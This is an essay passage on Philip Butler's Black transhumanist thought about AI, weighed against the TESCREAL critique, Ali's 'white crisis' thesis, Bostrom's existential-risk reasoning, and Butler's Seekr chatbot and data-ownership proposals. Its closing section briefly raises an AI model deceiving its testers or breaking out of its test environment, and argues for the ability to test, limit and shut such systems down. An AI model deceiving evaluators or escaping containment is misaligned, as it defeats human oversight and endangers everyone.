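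The result is partly due to how the papers were sorted. Each paper could go into only one main category, and Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics to include discrimination, so a paper mainly about racism would have been counted there. They acknowledge that the definitions were their main design decision. The whole sample also had only 254 papers that focused on race, and more than half of those appeared at three small ethics conferences. Researchers in most of machine learning rarely discuss race, including in fields with no particular connection to transhumanism, so a special inheritance from eugenics is unlikely to be the main reason.

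### Ali's "white crisis"

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing scholar at Britain's Open University, makes a separate accusation about the fear of AI. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”* (Ali, 2019), he defines a white crisis as a period when non-white people increasingly challenge white dominance and white people respond with anxiety. He cites Lothrop Stoddard's 1920 book about a "rising tide of color" as an early expression of such a crisis, and Donald Trump's election as a later response to one.

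Ali argues that talk of existential risk belongs to the same pattern. He says that since 1492 Europeans have ruled a world system in which they counted as human and others as less than human. When the others claim humanity too, white people become transhuman and everyone else is merely human, which preserves the distance between them. He interprets fear of the end of the world as fear of the end of white supremacy, and sees the experts who offer to save the world as the latest white saviours. He mentions a 2017 WIRED feature on "Earth's Guardians" whose photograph showed six people, all white.

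Ali says that white crisis contributes to transhumanism and gives it urgency, but that the movement also has other sources. This makes his thesis more believable and harder to test. For example, several Chinese computer scientists, including Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. White anxiety doesn't explain their concern well, but Ali can attribute it to one of the other sources.

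The weakest step is his concluding claim that the plausibility of the AI danger is a political question, not a philosophical or scientific one. White people could be right about the danger even if they worry about it for bad reasons. Studying who is afraid and how their fear benefits them can explain why the subject attracts money and magazine covers, but it can't show whether people could keep control of a machine more capable than they are.

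### Where Butler stands

Butler's book came out four years before Gebru and Torres coined their acronym. When Griese asked him in 2022 whether others were taking culturally specific approaches like his, he named Gebru and Safiya Noble, who studies racism in search engines, as working in the same area. Nothing else in the interview relates to the later debate. Jaiswal doesn't mention Butler in her summary of the TESCREAL paper, and Ali doesn't cite him in the 2019 article. The connection between Butler and the TESCREAL critique is that their arguments are similar.

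Butler agrees with much of the critics' diagnosis. Like Gebru and Torres, he thinks that people who speak for humanity have inherited a ranking of human beings, and like Ali, he thinks the category "human" was built to exclude. But while Gebru and Torres want engineers to build less ambitious systems, Butler wants Black people to become inventors, and he told Griese that technology has few limits beyond the imagination of the people making it. His chatbot, Seekr, would meet Gebru and Torres's standard because it has a defined job, but his Black posthuman transformer would not.

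Butler's disagreement with Ali goes deeper. Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, proposes thinking of AI as white supremacy itself rather than as a tool that white supremacists use, and doubts that anyone could decolonise it. If Ali is right, a Black AI is close to a contradiction. Butler's broad definition of technology helps him here. By that definition, Black people have been making technology for as long as they have been farming and speaking, and AI is a recent addition that they can bend to their own purposes. Ali also expects white people to move the line by claiming the name "transhuman" just as others reach "human". Butler instead gives the name "transhuman" to Black people first and tells them not to bother with "human".

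But if a racist history is a reason to give up the word "human", it should count against "transhuman" too, since one of the men who popularized that word went on to lead a eugenics society. Butler's explanation that transhumans lack the fixed boundaries of humans describes what he wants the word to mean, but does not change its history. His complaint that Black people never controlled the word "human" is a better answer. By that standard, a word's history matters less than who defines it now, and Butler can try to take over "transhuman" while its meaning is still unsettled. By the same standard, Black people who want to fight for control of "human" could do so too.

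## AI risk and alignment: what Butler addresses and what he leaves aside

People who work on the dangers of AI often say they are protecting humanity, so the dispute over who counts as human matters here too. Bostrom gave that aim much of its present form. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines a risk as existential if it could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

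### Whose future counts

Bostrom argues that reducing these risks does more expected good than almost anything else. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then produce an expected gain of a hundred million lives. Bostrom considers this figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With those included, he puts the number of possible lives at 10⁵² or more.

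The multiplication works only if the value of lives adds up and a life counts the same whenever it occurs, even if the person does not exist yet. Bostrom states these assumptions and says they could be relaxed. A reader who thinks that people alive now have a stronger claim than possible future people will get a much smaller number. Bostrom also limits the conclusion to people acting from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and calls it a rule of thumb.

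In his Georgetown essay, Butler says that he cares about the freedom and wellbeing of "Black people—not humans." He writes "not humans" because he rejects the category "human", not out of ill will towards anyone else. He also focuses on Black people because, he says, readers might take an argument addressed to everybody as having nothing to do with Black people, which he thinks often happens with universal solutions.

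Black people's descendants are among the 10¹⁶ future lives Bostrom counts, and each of them counts as much as anyone else. But Bostrom also sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. In his scheme, a disaster confined to "a distinct group" has only local scope, so it is not existential however terrible it is for that group. He remarks that the world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on a graph of world population, to show that extinction would be far worse, not to belittle those events. Still, someone whose people have lived through a "local" catastrophe has reason to doubt that planners who think on this scale will notice the next one.

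Bostrom defines humanity as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its species, so a future full of Butler's Black posthuman transformers could count as humanity's survival. Bostrom would not necessarily see a catastrophe if people changed themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, and he thinks that permanently preventing such changes might itself be a catastrophe.

### Ending a world without ending its people

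Butler does write about the end of worlds, in the sense of social orders. According to its abstract, *On Demon Time* seeks an end to white supremacist and anti-Black worlds. People can outlive a world in this sense, as many Black Americans outlived slavery. The essay also borrows time dilation from physics, where clocks can run at different rates for different observers, to describe how Black people experience time.

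The "upward apocalypse" of Butler's revolt spirituality is also the end of an order. In the passage Boss quotes, Butler says this long plan requires both "patience and intensity". Gaining positions of power may conflict with dismantling the systems that grant them, because people who spend decades rising within an institution often gain a stake in preserving it. Those carrying out the plan would also have to dismantle what is unjust without wrecking the hospitals and power stations that everyone, including Black people, depends on.

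Butler considers whether ending an order could destroy the people inside it. In the book's first chapter, he compares living within European language and concepts to feeling one's way through a dark tunnel. One way out is to demolish the tunnel, which is frightening because it may fall on those inside. "But, what if demolition is not suicide?" he asks, and he imagines Black people surviving to build something new. Although he is talking about language and not a physical collapse, his reasoning resembles a problem in the study of existential risk, where an action might free people or kill them and nobody can test it first. Bostrom would want to estimate the chance of each outcome. Butler hopes that people would survive but doesn't argue that they would.

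### Fear of AI and reasons for distrust

Butler thinks fear of AI is largely fear of losing rank. He told Simon in 2024 that most people who resist AI are worried about what it means to be human, by which he meant being something like an apex predator. He traced fears of AI to fears of aliens, and those to fears of being colonised, or of being "the thing that's probed but not the thing that's doing the probing." He contrasted this with the unease of people who have accepted what is coming, although they may not be the ones making it. He wants to persuade these people, particularly Black people, that they can change it and need not settle for "somebody else's future".

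Like Ali's account of white crisis, this explains a fear by the position of the people who have it and leaves open whether they are right. The comparison with colonialism may support them. Colonised peoples lost land, freedom and lives to newcomers who had better weapons and their own aims. If advanced AI could resemble those newcomers, the descendants of the colonised have more reason than most to take the danger seriously. The resemblance could be disputed because an AI would not inherit a coloniser's desire for land and labour, but the comparison would then explain the fear less well too.

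Butler treats distrust among Black people more sympathetically. According to its summary, his chapter *Black Theology × Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers scepticism in Black communities about narrow uses of AI and more speculative ideas such as general AI. The summary lists four subjects on which Black theologians and scholars of religion have already done useful work: white supremacy, surveillance and policing, consciousness, and God. Mayuri Patankar's review of the volume, AI and Faith's *The Ethics of Everything*, reports that Butler presents AI as an extension of state policing that can uphold white supremacy because of poor regulation and biased data.

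That could happen without a racist programmer. If police patrol a Black neighbourhood more heavily, they will record more arrests there. A program that learns from those arrests will predict more crime in that neighbourhood, and the police can cite the prediction as grounds for more patrols. In the Georgetown essay, Butler adds that companies and governments profit from the arrangement. He says the main way of making money from Black people's data has been to use it to watch them.

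### Whose values a chatbot serves

Alignment researchers want an AI system to do what people intend, while Butler is more interested in whose intentions it serves. He told Claremont School of Theology that he began to think about AI as a means to "accumulate sociopolitical power for Black people across the globe." A system could do exactly what its manufacturer intends without contributing to that goal.

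Butler thinks existing systems already favour some users. He told Griese that Siri and Alexa were initially white women and that whiteness remains the standard for how they speak, even with newer voices available. His alternative, Seekr, began in his doctoral work as a location-based device for keeping people in touch with their spiritual centre wherever they went. He then turned it into a chatbot, noticed that it sounded like him, and decided after talking to a friend that it was a Black AI.

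In 2022 Seekr was, in Butler's words, "a complex dialog tree". Designers write the questions for such a program in advance, and the user's answers determine which branch the conversation follows. Seekr drew on Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats a person as having several inner parts and helps them understand those parts without calling any of them an illness. Butler said a rival app tells users what is going on with them and makes a recommendation, while Seekr asks questions and lets them find their own answers. Users learn in the first conversation that Seekr is meant to be a ritual, so they should expect some repetition.

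A dialogue tree avoids much of the alignment problem because its designers can read everything it might tell a user. But it responds poorly to anything they did not foresee, which is a serious limitation when a user may be in distress.

According to its App Store listing, SPRAUTO's *Seekr bot*, Seekr can also switch to cognitive behavioural therapy or narrative psychology, depending on the conversation. A subscription costs $4.49 a month. The app tracks users' streaks and awards badges for the number of conversations they have. These features reward people for coming back, but the app's stated purpose is to help them reflect and manage their emotions, and someone who is getting better might need it less. This gap between what a system rewards and what its makers want is a basic alignment problem, and it arises here even though the makers' intentions are good.

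Butler's projects have since moved towards generative AI, in which a model composes its own replies. The Iliff AI Institute, which he directs, now describes Seekr as exploring the connections between generative AI, mental health and critical Black consciousness. The institute also has an open-source mental health agent, Introspect, which looks up passages of therapeutic literature to ground its conversations and includes crisis detection with automatic escalation. Designers cannot check a generative system's sentences in advance, so Introspect needs such safeguards more than a dialogue tree does.

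Another of the institute's projects is a language model trained on more than 120 years of Black literature. It has four voices, each for a different period, beginning with the turn of the twentieth century. This is a more direct attempt to change whose outlook a model reflects, because it changes what the model learns from. But Black writers have disagreed sharply with one another, so somebody still has to decide which of them the model should resemble.

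Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of Seekr, and its perfect score in Apple's App Store comes from three ratings. We therefore don't know whether Black users benefit more from Seekr than from an ordinary chatbot, or whether it handles emergencies safely.

### Owning the data

Seekr's users can choose whether to talk to it, but its designers decide what it is for. Butler's proposals about data would give ordinary people more influence. His research at Iliff School of Theology includes groundwork for a data ownership model, which he hopes will change how developers around the world make AI. He told Griese that data is labour and that people should own the record of what they do online. A neighbourhood could then pool its data and use the income to build a park or rebuild a block.

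In the Georgetown essay, Butler explains that people would have to act together for this to work, because one person's data is worth very little, while a large, well-organised collection is valuable. He suggests borrowing the methods behind non-fungible tokens, which are unique digital records of ownership. A community would register its data on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The ledger would track where the data went, and the people who supplied it would receive a royalty on each sale. The proceeds would pay for a Black basic income that no government agency controls. Butler says the necessary technology does not readily exist yet.

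Butler values the data market at $100.84 billion in 2022. If companies had divided all of that equally among the residents of the United States, each person would have received about $300. The market would have to grow many times larger before a community could live on its share.

Enforcement is harder still, because a blockchain can record the transactions that people enter in it but cannot detect a company that copies a file and enters nothing. Butler's proposal therefore needs courts or regulators to punish unrecorded use. A lasting public ledger of where Black people's data has gone might also help the institutions he accuses of watching them. Butler cites a related warning from the researcher Inte Gloerich that blockchains can extend colonialism by opening more of life to trade, and asks whether Black people could turn the technology against that purpose.

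Seekr does not seem to put the idea into practice yet. According to SPRAUTO, the app may collect usage data linked to a user's identity, as well as health and other sensitive information that is not linked to it. The listing does not mention paying users for this data, but it also does not indicate that anyone sells it.

Butler's other proposal is "precision over prediction". He told Griese that he had been working on a predictive model, but came to think that a machine might do better to turn its data into a question. He would like systems to use data specific to a town or neighbourhood and ask what would help the people there, instead of applying one algorithm to everyone. For example, a clinic could use its records to predict which patients will miss an appointment and give their places to others. It could also notice that many patients from one street miss morning appointments and ask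 them why. They might answer that the first bus arrives too late.

Asking questions is a sensible rule for systems that provide services, since it lets people correct a mistaken assumption before anyone acts on it. But detailed local data is just as useful to the police. Precision makes a system better at whatever its owner wants it to do, which is presumably why Butler pairs precision with ownership. In 2026, Religion News Service introduced a conversation with Butler by asking whether AI's deepest promise is better questions. The introduction distinguishes his work from other recent discussions of AI, including those full of "doomsday language".

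### Losing control

Ownership and cultural fit don't guarantee that a system will do what its owners want. In the first chapter of his book, the transformer and Georgetown essays, and the interviews with Griese and Simon, Butler does not discuss how people might lose control of a capable AI or how a model might deceive its testers. He says a good deal about misuse by governments and companies, but in these texts he does not consider a criminal or a small group using AI to cause mass harm.

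In the book's first chapter, Butler mentions extinction only when he lists dangers of experimental technology, particularly genetic engineering, that transhumanists claim to acknowledge: disease, harmful mutations and "extinction level population drops". He then turns to how transhumanists treat race. In the transformer essay, the danger Butler raises is outside interference. He mentions that the transformer's sneeze could carry tiny drones in every droplet, but doesn't discuss what would happen if the drones malfunctioned or a transformer used them on its neighbours.

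The Chicago story follows the same pattern. Facial recognition protects Black neighbourhoods from unwanted visitors. An AI called Halo, built into the residents' contact lenses and earpieces, teaches them about one another's social and physical boundaries. A fault in Halo could mislead a whole community at once, but the danger in the story is that the government might discover the residents' unapproved technology. The only robot involved in any violence is a delivery machine, which the main character's mother shoots.

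Butler's philosophy gives him a reason to go further. In the same essay, he extends personhood to everything that exists, because anything on the planet might have a will, which he defines as combining "agency, resolution, and desire". By that reasoning, an AI might have desires of its own, and its makers would need to know what they were. The question bears on his own work, because he has designed artificial cognitive architectures for "synthetic evolving life forms", according to a biographical note from the Political Theology Network.

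The obvious objection to leaving this aside is that a global catastrophe would kill Black people too. This objection does not depend on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives or on impersonal concern for humankind. Butler's upward apocalypse takes several generations, and extinction at any point would end it. Putting different people in charge would also not be enough to prevent a loss of control, because an agent capable of breaking out of its test environment would be no easier to contain if a Black-owned laboratory had built it.

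Butler could answer that control by the people now building AI is itself a danger. If alignment means that an AI reliably does what its owner wants, a police force with an aligned AI can watch a Black neighbourhood more thoroughly than before. His criticism of the word "human" also applies to phrases such as "human control", which do not specify who will give the orders.

Some evidence suggests that researchers neglect this side of the problem. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered the power of large technology companies or the politics around them. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to the conditions in which companies and governments use AI. Their search dates from September 2024 and excludes the books and blog posts where much of the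 debate takes place, so it may miss writers who discuss corporate power. Their findings still support Butler's suspicion that experts can study a threat to everyone without asking who owns the AI systems.

This worry fits within Bostrom's framework. One of his four classes of existential risk is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches the height of its technological powers but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Bostrom considers this about as serious as extinction. A racist order made permanent with obedient machines would be a plausible example, and he and Butler could share the goal of preventing it.

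An uncontrolled AI system can be dangerous whoever owns it. If Black people build powerful AI, as Butler hopes, they will need reliable ways to test it, limit what it can do and shut it down. Much of that work has little to do with whose values the system is supposed to serve, and Butler could use it without accepting Bostrom's view of humanity.
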